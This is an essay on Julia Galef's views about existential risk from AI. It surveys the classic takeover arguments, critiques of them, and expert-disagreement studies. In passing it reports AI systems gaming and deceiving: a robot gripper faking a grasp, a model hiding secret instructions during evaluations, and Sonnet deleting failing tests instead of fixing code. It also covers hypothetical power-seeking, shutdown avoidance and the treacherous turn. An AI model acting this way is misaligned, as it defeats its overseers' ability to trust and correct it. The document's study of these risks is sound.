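# Julia Galef's public views on the arguments for existential risk from AI

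## Galef's work and the classic arguments for AI risk

Julia Galef is an American writer and speaker on reasoning. From 2010 to 2021 she hosted the interview podcast *Rationally Speaking*, at first with the philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci and then alone from April 2015. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and cognitive bias. She left in 2016 to focus on writing, and her book *The Scout Mindset* came out in April 2021. In 2017 Galef gave examples of questions that divide thoughtful, well-informed people, and the first was whether superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

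Scout mindset is Galef's term for the motivation "to see things as they are, not as you wish they were". She contrasts it with soldier mindset, the habit of reasoning in defence of what one already believes. Much of the book is practical advice on noticing one's own bias, putting numbers on confidence, and treating a mistake as a reason to update rather than a defeat. In earlier talks and interviews, Galef also distinguished epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs by logic and probability, from instrumental rationality, which is choosing the action that best serves one's goals, whatever they are. The two are easy to separate in the case of AI risk, because a person can be quite unsure how likely a disaster is and still have to decide whether to work on preventing it.

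CFAR brought Galef close to the people who developed the case for worrying about AI. It began as a spin-off of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that works on the dangers of very capable AI. In December 2016, the year Galef left, CFAR announced that it would focus on the thinking skills of people working to reduce existential risk from AI. Her colleagues' views are not evidence of her own, but any verdict she gives on AI risk has to address their arguments.

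### The argument in four steps

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The classic AI risk arguments, which Yudkowsky set out in essays from the mid-2000s and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), conclude that such a system would by default pursue goals harmful to humans and be able to achieve them. In the standard illustration, the owners of a factory give a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system then has a reason to seize money and political influence, which would help it make more paperclips, and to stop the owners, who might switch it off once they see what it is doing. The example is meant to show how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong when a very capable system pursues it, and is not offered as a forecast.

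Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to the subject through Bostrom's book, found it convincing, and later changed his mind. In a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he explains where he thinks the reasoning fails. By contrast, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the case for AI risk to readers who have seen modern AI.

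The case starts with the claim that superintelligence is possible and that nothing in particular keeps AI at the human level. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can make an AI larger by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the evolution of larger human brains. In the board game Go, programs had never won a match against the weakest human professionals, but within a year they never lost one to the strongest.

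The bare possibility is hard to deny. A better objection concerns the form superhuman ability would take. Garfinkel's colleague Eric Drexler argued that people overrate the role of very general systems. Specialised systems often do better at their one task, so the world might end up with superhuman ability spread over many narrow tools, with no single agent in charge of them. In the online question-and-answer thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a reader countered that somebody has to direct all those tools, and a faster, cleverer director would make the whole arrangement more effective. Garfinkel found this plausible but wasn't sure. Some of the support for Drexler's view is also dated. Garfinkel mentioned that researchers found it easier to build one system per Atari game than one system for all of them, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models.

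The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Garfinkel rejects the usual reply from newspaper critics, that a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. He is surely right, because knowing what people want doesn't entail pursuing it. MIRI makes the same point about present systems, which can answer an ethics test as their developers would like without having human values.

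His own objection is that the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Developers do not first make something intelligent and then give it a goal. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, provides both the device's "goal" of a steady temperature and its ability to keep one. Similarly, a robot that learns to clean houses from a reward for removing dust will rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Its makers will see the mistake long before the robot can do anything worse, and they cannot sell a useful robot until they find a better way of conveying what they want. If he is right, progress in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) determines how soon useful systems arrive. In the classic arguments, by contrast, superintelligence arrives regardless of progress in alignment, so alignment must be ready by then.

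The reply is that methods can work well enough for people to adopt them but not well enough to prevent harm. Garfinkel himself describes this "unhappy valley" with the case of an AI that plans cities. Its plans look sensible, so officials adopt them, and the harm appears too slowly for anyone to trace it back to a slightly wrong goal. MIRI goes further and says that training shapes behaviour without determining the goal behind it. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well enough until people invented junk food. So goals may well develop alongside abilities and still turn out wrong. The two sides mainly disagree about how far those goals are likely to be from the intended ones, which thought experiments about paperclips can't settle.

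The third step is called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal is, more resources will usually help and being switched off will usually hinder, so most goals give a capable system reasons to gather power and avoid shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. MIRI draws a comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility to its opponent. A superintelligence pursuing an unintended goal in the physical world would similarly treat people as obstacles or raw material.

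Garfinkel objects to the inference that because most possible goals would make an AI harmful, the AI we build will probably have a harmful goal. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has them all shut, but nobody concludes that airlines will fly with open windows. Engineers aim for the rare designs that work. Predicting what AI will be like therefore requires looking at how it is developed, and constant testing and correction may lead to harmless designs even if they make up a tiny share of the possible ones.

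MIRI still uses a counting argument of this kind, comparing humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. But its case no longer rests on counting alone. The essay first argues that developers cannot choose an AI's goals, because they "grow" neural networks by automatic adjustment and cannot tell what goals have formed inside. Researchers at the institute have also described a specific way a system could end up with the wrong goal, which they call mesa-optimisation. During training, the system acquires a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the same behaviour until circumstances change. Garfinkel said he did not fully understand why this should be expected, and that in 2020 the idea rested on very little published work.

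An AI could also have a reason to take control but lack the power to do so. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled ten arguments for existential risk from AI with counterarguments to each, notes that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not come to dominate them. Humans may owe their position more to culture and accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence. MIRI responds by picturing AI as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than anyone else and share everything they learn. This considerably weakens the objection, because such a nation would have culture as well as intelligence.

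### Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

The last step in the argument is that people could not fix problems as they appeared, which makes the earlier steps more alarming. An AI that matched human researchers could improve its own design, the improved version could do so again, and its ability might pass the human level too fast for anyone to learn from errors.

Garfinkel's main objection is that the classic arguments rest on an unstated "brain in a box" assumption, in which AI changes little for years and then, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears with the full range of human abilities. He put the probability of roughly this kind of jump below 10%, though he called the figure somewhat made up. If progress is gradual, many moderately capable systems will come first, and their failures will be early and small. He cited a simulated robot gripper that learned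 to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object. With millions of systems in use, he argued, this kind of deception should become obvious well before any system could use it to do catastrophic harm.

Defenders have two replies. The first is the treacherous turn, the idea that a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, so good behaviour in tests proves little. The second applies even if nothing sudden happens. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a defender of the essay compares AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. The dragon may take a decade to grow up, but there is still a first day on which it could burn the city down, and what its keepers learned when it was small has to work that day, with no chance to test it beforehand. MIRI calls this getting it right on the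 "first critical try".

A critic in the same discussion accepts that there is such a day but denies that much follows from it. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, the critic argues, so anyone who expects a method to fail under new conditions has to say which difference will make it fail. The critic estimated that three years with AI of roughly human level, before anything far beyond it, would make a takeover about three times less likely, a large reduction but still far from safety. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares seem to have changed their view of this step. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that they used to argue from a fairly sudden jump and have now tried to adopt a much broader view, though the reviewer doubts that they have fully given up the old one.

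Events since 2020 support one part of Garfinkel's forecast and cast doubt on another. He was right that deception would appear early and in clumsy forms. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations and made poor calculations about when to lie. But he also hoped that developers who saw such failures would not carry on regardless, and the dragon's author asks why they have not halted, given that Anthropic's Sonnet model had been deleting tests its code failed instead of fixing the code. The case for gradual progress as a safeguard now depends mostly on whether people act on warning signs.

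### Doubting an argument and doubting its conclusion

In the question-and-answer thread, Garfinkel put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next century at 0.1% to 1%, and called this "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". That is low compared with the estimates of others who work on the problem. MIRI's research leadership says upward of 90% if governments do not step in forcefully and soon, and the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) says about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. In 2020, Garfinkel said he would encourage a machine learning researcher to take up AI safety, but would not urge someone drawn to preventing pandemics to switch. He now directs GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, and wrote in its annual report for 2025 that its work "has never been more important".

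In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though he is less certain. He does not know how worried to be, and he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for that reason. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

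Garfinkel used a comparison with mathematics to explain to Lempel and colleagues how he can reject the reasoning and keep some of the worry. Suppose a reader finds a doubtful assumption and a missing step in a published proof. The proof does not establish the theorem, but the theorem may still be true, and somebody may repair the gap or find another proof. Garfinkel said his remaining concern comes from the much more general thought that AI systems already have safety problems, later systems will probably be far more powerful, and the danger may grow with the power.

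An invented example puts numbers on this. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. Imagine someone with a credence of 0.3 that the classic argument is sound, that is, that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. If it is sound, this person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5. If it is not, catastrophe could still come about in some other way, and the person puts that risk at 0.02. The total risk is each figure weighted by the credence in its case:

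0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.15 + 0.014 = 0.164

So a person who thinks the argument probably fails should still put the probability of a catastrophe at about one in six. It does not take much scepticism to get to 0.3. Someone who gives each of the four steps a credence of 0.74, assuming the steps before it hold, gets 0.3 by multiplying them. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* summarises a well-known estimate that Joe Carlsmith, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made by the same method. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

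If a good critique lowers the imagined person's credence in the argument from 0.3 to 0.1, the total falls to 0.068. If it lowers the credence to zero, the total is still 0.02, because a flaw in this argument doesn't make the other routes to disaster less likely. AI Impacts lists several, including AI that speeds up the invention of other catastrophic technologies and competition that pushes everyone into risks nobody wanted. Anyone who wants to dismiss the conclusion has to argue against those other routes separately. Somebody who says in public only that the classic arguments are weak has revealed just one of the three numbers, which is not enough to work out how worried they are.

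## What Galef has said about the risk and the arguments for it

Galef's most direct remarks on AI risk come from Wiblin (2017), *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational*, an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The interview took place in San Francisco at Effective Altruism Global, the main yearly conference of a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Galef treated AI risk as an open question and said she might change her own work if some catastrophe began to look close and probable. She did not put a probability on AI risk, and the published descriptions of her later podcast episodes on AI and existential risk contain none either.

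She also didn't go through the steps of the classic arguments. Most of the hour was about podcasting, Twitter, academic research and how to reason well, and she mentioned AI by name only twice. Readers can only infer her view at the time from how she put the question and from her choice of career, which is much weaker evidence than a plain statement.

### Whether superintelligence is near, and whether it would go well

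Galef was then hosting conversations between experts who disagreed, and she gave Wiblin examples of suitable topics. Her first was "is super intelligent AI something that's on the horizon or not?", followed by how probable a good outcome would be if it came. Her others were what to do about San Francisco's housing crisis and whether ending mass incarceration is feasible or desirable. She gave whether astrology is real as an example of an unsuitable topic.

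The contrast with astrology is the nearest she came to an opinion on the arguments as a whole. She wanted questions over which "thoughtful, reasonable people can have different models", so she evidently thought that reasonable people could disagree about whether superintelligence would go badly. That is incompatible with dismissing the whole subject as science fiction, or with thinking the classic arguments so plainly right that only ignorance could explain doubt. But it doesn't show that her own view was halfway between those positions. People often hold firm views on prisons or housing while accepting that their opponents are reasonable, and Galef could have put the chance of disaster at 2% or at 60% and still chosen this example.

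She asked about arrival and outcome separately, and the difference matters. Take two invented people. Ann has a credence of 0.9 that superintelligence will arrive within thirty years, and puts the chance of disaster at 0.05 if it does. Ben has a credence of only 0.1 that it will arrive, but puts the chance of disaster at 0.45 if it does. Their totals are the same:

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045

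If both became certain that superintelligence was coming, Ann's total would rise only from 4.5% to 5%, but Ben's would rise to 45%. The rapid progress in AI since 2017 is mainly evidence about whether superintelligence is coming. Whether that progress should have made Galef much more worried depends on what she thought would happen if superintelligence came, which she didn't say.

Her wording was also broader than existential risk. An outcome can fail to be good without killing anybody, as when people live comfortably but leave every decision to machines. Whether that is bad depends on one's standard. Galef described something like hers when she said of social media that if people knew how an app affected them and still wanted to use it as much as before, she would not be willing to claim that it was hurting them. She thought this perhaps made her a preference utilitarian, someone who judges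 outcomes by whether people get what they want rather than by how much pleasure or suffering they feel. She did not apply this standard to AI, but by it she might accept some futures that others would find degrading. Extinction would still be terrible, since nearly everyone wants to go on living.

When Wiblin asked where her career might be in five or ten years, Galef balked at ten and wondered who could know what the world would look like by then. This was probably not a forecast, since people often say such things about careers, she was soon joking about becoming a dentist, and she was happy to plan five years ahead.

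### Whether to drop everything and work on one risk

Wiblin asked Galef what she could learn in the next few years that would change the direction of her career. She answered that she might move her "attention and resources" to one global catastrophic risk if she "updated significantly" towards thinking it "imminent and likely". Such risks threaten very serious harm worldwide and include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. She did not single out any of them.

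Galef apparently did not think in 2017 that AI, or any other single danger, was both imminent and likely, since she would have needed a significant update to reach that view. A person as alarmed as MIRI's leadership is now could hardly have given her answer, but someone less alarmed could still have been worried. She might have thought an AI catastrophe was likely but several decades away, or possible soon but unlikely. She might also have worried about several risks, none of them large enough on its own to justify giving up her other work.

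We can infer a little about timing from her reason for staying where she was. She thought that if influential people used methods of thinking that tend towards accuracy, the world would get better results across many possible futures. She admitted that this was a "very indirect connection", and that it might not be the best use of her time if one risk suddenly loomed. Better judgement takes years to spread among officials and funders, so promoting it is a decent response to a disaster thirty years away but a poor one to a disaster next year. Galef therefore seems to have expected at least several years in which clearer thinking could still help, though we can't infer from this when she expected superintelligence.

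Her choice of work says even less about probability, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that one person working directly on a risk could remove a ten-millionth of it, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If its probability is p, the expected number of lives saved is:

p × 0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800p

If the same person's work on reasoning saves an expected 100 lives, they should switch once p is above 100/800, or 12.5%. If they would be ten times as effective in direct work, the threshold falls to 1.25%. If they would be a tenth as effective, direct work saves at most 80 lives, so they should keep working on reasoning even if they are certain that disaster is coming. Galef called herself a generalist by nature, so she may well have thought she would be less useful in a narrow technical field. Some of the good she hoped to do by improving people's reasoning could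 also come from better decisions about AI.

Garfinkel, too, thought that AI risk deserved a lot of work, but not that everyone should switch to it. Galef's remark is consistent with a view like his or with a considerably more worried one.

Her career advice doesn't clarify this. Wiblin asked what a twenty-year-old who liked her work should study, and she suggested behavioural economics or cognitive science, to test whether any training improves people's judgement in real life. She did not mention AI, but that means little because he had asked about human rationality. She also wondered whether effective altruism was growing too fast. She said that a political movement can use anybody's money and votes, while a scientific community has to be choosier to keep up the quality of its discussions, and that effective altruism is somewhere in between. She had earlier named AI and animal welfare as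 examples of the movement's causes. If her worry was right, it applied to recruiting people to work on AI risk as much as to the other causes, but she was unsure of it and did not connect it to AI.

### Whether the arguments are any good

Wiblin also asked Galef what mistakes might be being made by effective altruists and the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well that includes CFAR. She said that a large part of both groups seemed to rely too heavily on explicit reasoning, meaning whatever conclusion follows from a stated framework. She was not giving a verdict on the classic arguments, though a sceptic might quote her against them because they proceed step by step from stated premises to a very strange conclusion.

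Her example, though, was utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone taken together. She was troubled by people endorsing breaking promises whenever utilitarian calculations favour it. She recommended *Integrity for Consequentialists*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as a revision that works better than the standard utilitarian model. These remarks are not about whether machines will pursue harmful goals.

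She praised both communities for taking counterintuitive results seriously and said that the world needs a lot more of that. She advised treating discomfort with a conclusion as a reason to go back and look for the fault in the argument, not as a reason to reject the conclusion. With the AI arguments, that would mean doing roughly what Garfinkel did when he found the "brain in a box" assumption. Her warning applies more directly to how people act on their fears. Someone who decided that preventing extinction justified lying to the public would be making something like the mistake she described, even if the danger were real.

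Galef was willing to judge an alarming claim about technology when she had looked into it. One of her guests had argued that phones and social media seriously threatened human happiness and society. Galef told Wiblin that she doubted the data linking apps to depression and anxiety, but would be pretty concerned if the research turned out to be really well done. On AI, she named no evidence she doubted and no finding that would change her mind.

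Galef's pessimism about legislators bears on the last step of the classic arguments, whether people would correct mistakes in time. She said the effects of legislators' decisions are distant and uncertain, while approval or blame comes at once, and she expected strong pressure against accuracy wherever its drawbacks come first and its benefits are doubtful. A slowly building danger from AI would fit this description well. But she was talking about lawmakers in general, and the early, visible failures that Garfinkel predicts would give politicians feedback much sooner than most policies do. Her remark gives some reason to doubt that governments would act on warnings, but no reason to think that the warnings would be few or late.

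### AI on her podcast

Galef also discussed AI as host of *Rationally Speaking*, where it is harder to tell what she thought. She told Wiblin that the show was meant to promote an approach to knowledge, so she liked to ask guests what counts as good evidence in their field and how confident anyone can be. She particularly enjoyed getting them to think on the spot. A sceptical question from her may therefore mean that she doubted the guest, or only that she wanted to hear the answer.

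In the 2019 Rationally Speaking episode *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence*, Galef interviewed Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner argued that the notion of an "AI arms race" is flawed and that common measures overstate China's abilities. This bears on the risk because developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to skimp on safety. Galef raised the often-cited fact that China publishes more papers on deep learning than the United States, and asked whether the count was a meaningful measure. Toner thought it contained some information but should not settle the matter. Galef also said in passing that deep learning was the dominant approach in AI and was producing a lot of powerful results. Few people would have disputed that in 2019, and it doesn't show when, or whether, she expected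 superintelligence.

In the 2021 Rationally Speaking episode *Humanity on the precipice*, Galef interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, mainly about existential risk. They talked about climate change, pandemics and AI, what had led Ord to take such risks more seriously, and which ones he considers overrated or underrated. They also discussed how to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is hard because one has never happened. Galef still thought the subject worth an episode four years after the interview with Wiblin, but she could have thought so even if she considered the risk small.

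Galef and the philosopher Amanda Askell discussed what to do when a probability is very low and the stakes are very high. They started from Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because the possible reward is enormous and little is lost if the belief is wrong. They then discussed whether people should round very small risks down to zero, and whether it matters if a risk is measurable. These questions matter to somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but wildly unlikely. They matter much less at the probabilities that most participants in the AI debate defend, since people routinely insure against even a one-in-a-thousand risk, which is Garfinkel's lower figure.

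Her affiliations are no better evidence of her views. Penguin Random House's undated biography, *Julia Galef*, lists her as an adviser to OpenAI and says that she works with Open Philanthropy. Many readers will guess from this, and from her years at CFAR, that she is worried about AI. Galef told Wiblin that readers infer a writer's opinions from the sort of people who usually say similar things. She said that this is not wholly irrational, but that it often leads them to misread what the writer has said. The guess about Galef is particularly weak, because a person might advise an AI company either because they fear what it is building or because they are eager to see it built.

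## How Galef studied disagreement among experts

When Galef spoke to Wiblin in 2017, she was working part-time on a project about why experts disagree. She had come up with the idea, which she called the Update Project, and Open Philanthropy hired her as a contractor to run it. In her circles, an update is a revision to one's model, the beliefs and assumptions a person reasons from. Galef explains in *The Update Project*, an undated page on her website, that "changing one's mind" sounds weighty and dramatic, and she wanted a word for something people should do all the time.

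Each conversation started from a question that thoughtful, well-informed people disagreed about and whose answer affected how somebody should try to improve the world. Galef got to know experts on different sides and invited them to dinner, along with non-experts from technology, finance, government and the media who had money or influence to direct. The experts compared their models and looked for where they disagreed, while the other guests heard the best arguments on each side. She told Wiblin she hoped that within five years there would be a loose community of about a hundred such people who had thought hard about the dozen most important issues for the future and were acting on their conclusions.

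Two of the thirteen questions Galef lists in *Open questions* are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. One is how "bullish" to be about AGI given recent progress, and the other is how hard we should expect AGI to be, before looking at that progress. Both concern whether and when AGI will come. The list leaves out the other half of the question she put to Wiblin, whether the outcome would be good. The nearest item is which new technologies could greatly affect humanity's future, for good or ill.

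She wrote up some of the questions as short essays. Galef (2017), in *When is overconfidence useful (if ever)?*, describes a split between entrepreneurs, who tend to think that nobody would attempt anything ambitious without overconfidence, and people in finance and academia, who expect it to lead to bad projects and hide fixable flaws. *Can we intentionally improve the world?* contrasts Planners, who pick the world's most important problems and try to solve them, with Hayekians, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who think most such plans fail and that people do more good by pursuing whatever interests them. Planners can cite the polio vaccination campaigns as a success, and Hayekians can cite Marxism as a failure. Both can cite Bell Laboratories, where the telephone company AT&T paid for useful inventions but let its researchers explore freely. Galef does not side with either camp.

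### Understanding as the goal

Galef's main tool was the crux, an underlying belief that, if changed, would change one's view of the main question. In her example, she thinks eating meat is fine because animals cannot suffer, though she doesn't actually believe this. Learning that they can suffer would change her mind, so animal suffering is a crux for her. Wiblin might object to eating meat because he thinks caging animals is wrong in itself. He would still object even if she proved to him that animals feel nothing.

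A double crux is a crux that both sides share, so settling it should change one side's mind. CFAR teaches a formal procedure for finding double cruxes, with the goal of reaching agreement. Galef also looked for cruxes, but she didn't aim for agreement. She asked her guests to work out, as precisely as they could, what each of them believed and where and why they differed.

Galef's hunch was that aiming for understanding changes more minds than aiming to persuade. Wiblin suggested that people resist less when understanding a view doesn't commit them to adopting it, and Galef agreed that this was part of the reason. She also thought that people who are trying to persuade miss important details, so their arguments have little to do with why the other person believes what they do. She had no controlled test of her hunch, and said that the project was far from a randomised trial.

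She still wanted guests to share their opinions. One of the project's stated values is "strong opinions, weakly held". Galef thinks clever people too often decline to have a view because they aren't experts, and that they would learn more by making a guess clear enough for someone to prove wrong.

### A dinner about technology and attention

At the dinner Galef described to Wiblin, the guests discussed how big a problem it is that technology companies can keep people hooked on their devices. One guest thought it was a serious threat and argued that, by their own standards, effective altruists should give it more attention. Galef disagreed. The group found three or four major cruxes. Resolving any one of them would not have reversed anyone's position, but it would have made someone less confident.

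Some were empirical. A better study could settle Galef's doubts about the data linking apps to depression and anxiety, for example.

The main philosophical disagreement was over how to tell whether an app is hurting people. Galef would go by what informed users said when offered a way to limit their own access. The other guest thought technology had already corrupted people's judgement too much for their answer to count. He called this false consciousness, a Marxist term for being mistaken about one's own interests. He also said nobody could really picture a society less dominated by technology to compare with this one, though Wiblin remarked that he could remember life before Facebook.

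Better data on depression would not resolve that dispute, because the two of them disagreed about what the data would have to show. But evidence could bear on part of Galef's position, her belief that people who are consistently unhappy doing something will choose to do less of it. Later in the interview, when Wiblin called Twitter dystopian and admitted he read it every day, she told him he was evidence against that belief.

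### Wiblin's objection

Wiblin had not tried double crux, but he was suspicious of it. He said that people form gut judgements from a huge number of experiences over a lifetime and end up with worldviews that differ "in a thousand tiny ways". He compared these differences to the brushstrokes of a painting, none of which makes the picture by itself. If he is right, two people can disagree without any single belief dividing them, and a search for one would fail.

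Galef largely conceded the point. She said that it was pretty rare to find a single double crux that would reverse either person's view, and that CFAR was simplifying when it presented the technique that way, much as an economics teacher would. She still thought it was a useful framework. She used the dinner on attention as an example of what usually happens, which is that people find a few partial cruxes, some about facts and some about values.

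Even that may be optimistic for AI risk. In *The Crux List*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected questions whose answers could change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AGI. The list grew long, and he concluded that there is "no compact central disagreement", only many smaller ones that affect each other. He thinks this helps explain why people reach such different and confident conclusions.

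### Outreach and neutrality

Wiblin asked whether the project was more outreach than research. Galef said she wouldn't call it a research project, though she was learning which questions and thought experiments help people find their cruxes. She accepted that one could call it outreach or community building. As she understood it, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influential people to engage seriously with topics in or near effective altruism, and also hoped they would pick up its habits of thought, such as asking what would change their minds.

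On her website Galef calls the project "pretty much ideologically neutral". She writes that she has opinions on the questions themselves but does not try to promote them while running the project. She assumed that smart people who evaluate ideas together using good methods will, on average, reach more accurate views. Her account of the attention dinner is somewhat at odds with her claim of neutrality, since she argued for one side while hosting.

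The choice of topics is a bigger problem for the claim. AI was among Galef's topics partly because of the interests of the movement around her, and partly because of the state of expert opinion. An investor who listens to experts debate whether superintelligence is near will probably come away thinking that the question matters, even if the sceptic had the better arguments. Galef could therefore treat both answers fairly and still make the question seem more important, which is roughly what she took Karnofsky to want. This is no reason to distrust what her guests learned about each other's models.

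### A larger test on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, later tried something similar on AI risk with far more time and many more numbers. This was not Galef's project, although Open Philanthropy funded it too, and one of its authors was Philip Tetlock, whose work on improving judgement she had praised to Wiblin. FRI calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 22 people who differed sharply over the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

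Half of the participants were worried domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The sceptical half were mostly superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions but don't necessarily know much about AI. Both groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. Their instructions, which were close to Galef's, were to better understand where they agreed and disagreed and to propose cruxes. Here, the cruxes had to be events that could be checked, usually by 2030.

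The table gives the main results, some of which come from an interview with Ezra Karger, FRI's research director (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and human wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

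| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' moved by 0.02 percentage points. Discussion may explain only part of the concerned group's fall, because many participants gave other reasons for moving. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

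Poor engagement does not seem to explain why the groups' views moved so little. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics, who were less familiar with the subject, put in more than twice as many hours. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement, though nobody has tried that. FRI had also picked people who disagreed strongly to begin with, so an undecided official at one of Galef's dinners might be easier to persuade.

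So people can understand each other's models quite well and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. This suggests that neither seeking understanding nor seeking to persuade is likely to change many minds on this subject. It doesn't refute Galef's hunch that seeking understanding changes more minds, because FRI had no second group that tried to persuade. FRI had much more success with her main aim, an accurate picture of where the models diverge.

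### What the two groups disagreed about

The groups roughly agreed that powerful AI will arrive this century, though Karger cautioned that they might disagree about how big an advance that would be. They disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. These disagreements correspond fairly closely to the steps of the classic arguments.

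More general differences in outlook lay behind them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected the same for humanity once something more intelligent exists. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Wiblin had predicted roughly this.

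The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms. Karger took this to mean that both groups are worried and mainly disagree about timing. That seems only partly right, since the thousand-year question also included outcomes far milder than extinction. One reader of the study, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome and found the emphasis on extinction misleading. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

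The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. A positive finding would have raised the sceptics' risk about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so they expected to learn very little from it. If r is their risk, in per cent, after a negative finding, then for their figures to be consistent:

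0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × r = 0.1, so r ≈ 0.091

They were 99% sure that the result would change their estimates by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that this crux would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Individual participants often had stronger cruxes than that. For example, a concerned person might start with a risk estimate of 25%, then lower it to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, or raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. At least half of the people in each group had a question that mattered about that much to them. Galef's distinction between a crux and a double crux is useful here, because plenty of evidence could change one person's mind, but very little of it would bring two opponents closer to agreement.

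A rough calculation shows why a disagreement made of many small parts is so hard to resolve. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median of 20% amounted to odds of 0.25, about 208 times the sceptics' odds. Suppose ten separate, equally important considerations make up this difference. Each then multiplies the odds by about 1.7, since 1.7 to the tenth power is roughly 200. A sceptic who concedes one goes from 0.12% to 0.2%. A concerned participant who concedes one goes from 20% to 13%, which is still about a hundred times the sceptics' figure. If there were a thousand considerations, like Wiblin's thousand brushstrokes, conceding one would change the estimate too little to notice.

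Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it could also be deference. If it is deference, Galef's plan for a community of a hundred influential people has a weakness, because the rest could follow a few early converts without anyone examining the arguments.

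### What 2030 may settle

Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, when it should be clearer which group was better at forecasting AI over a few years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good short-term record should support a group's estimate for 2100.

The METR crux may be hard to judge because its wording is ambiguous. Another reader of the study pointed out that avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy can replace another, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder.

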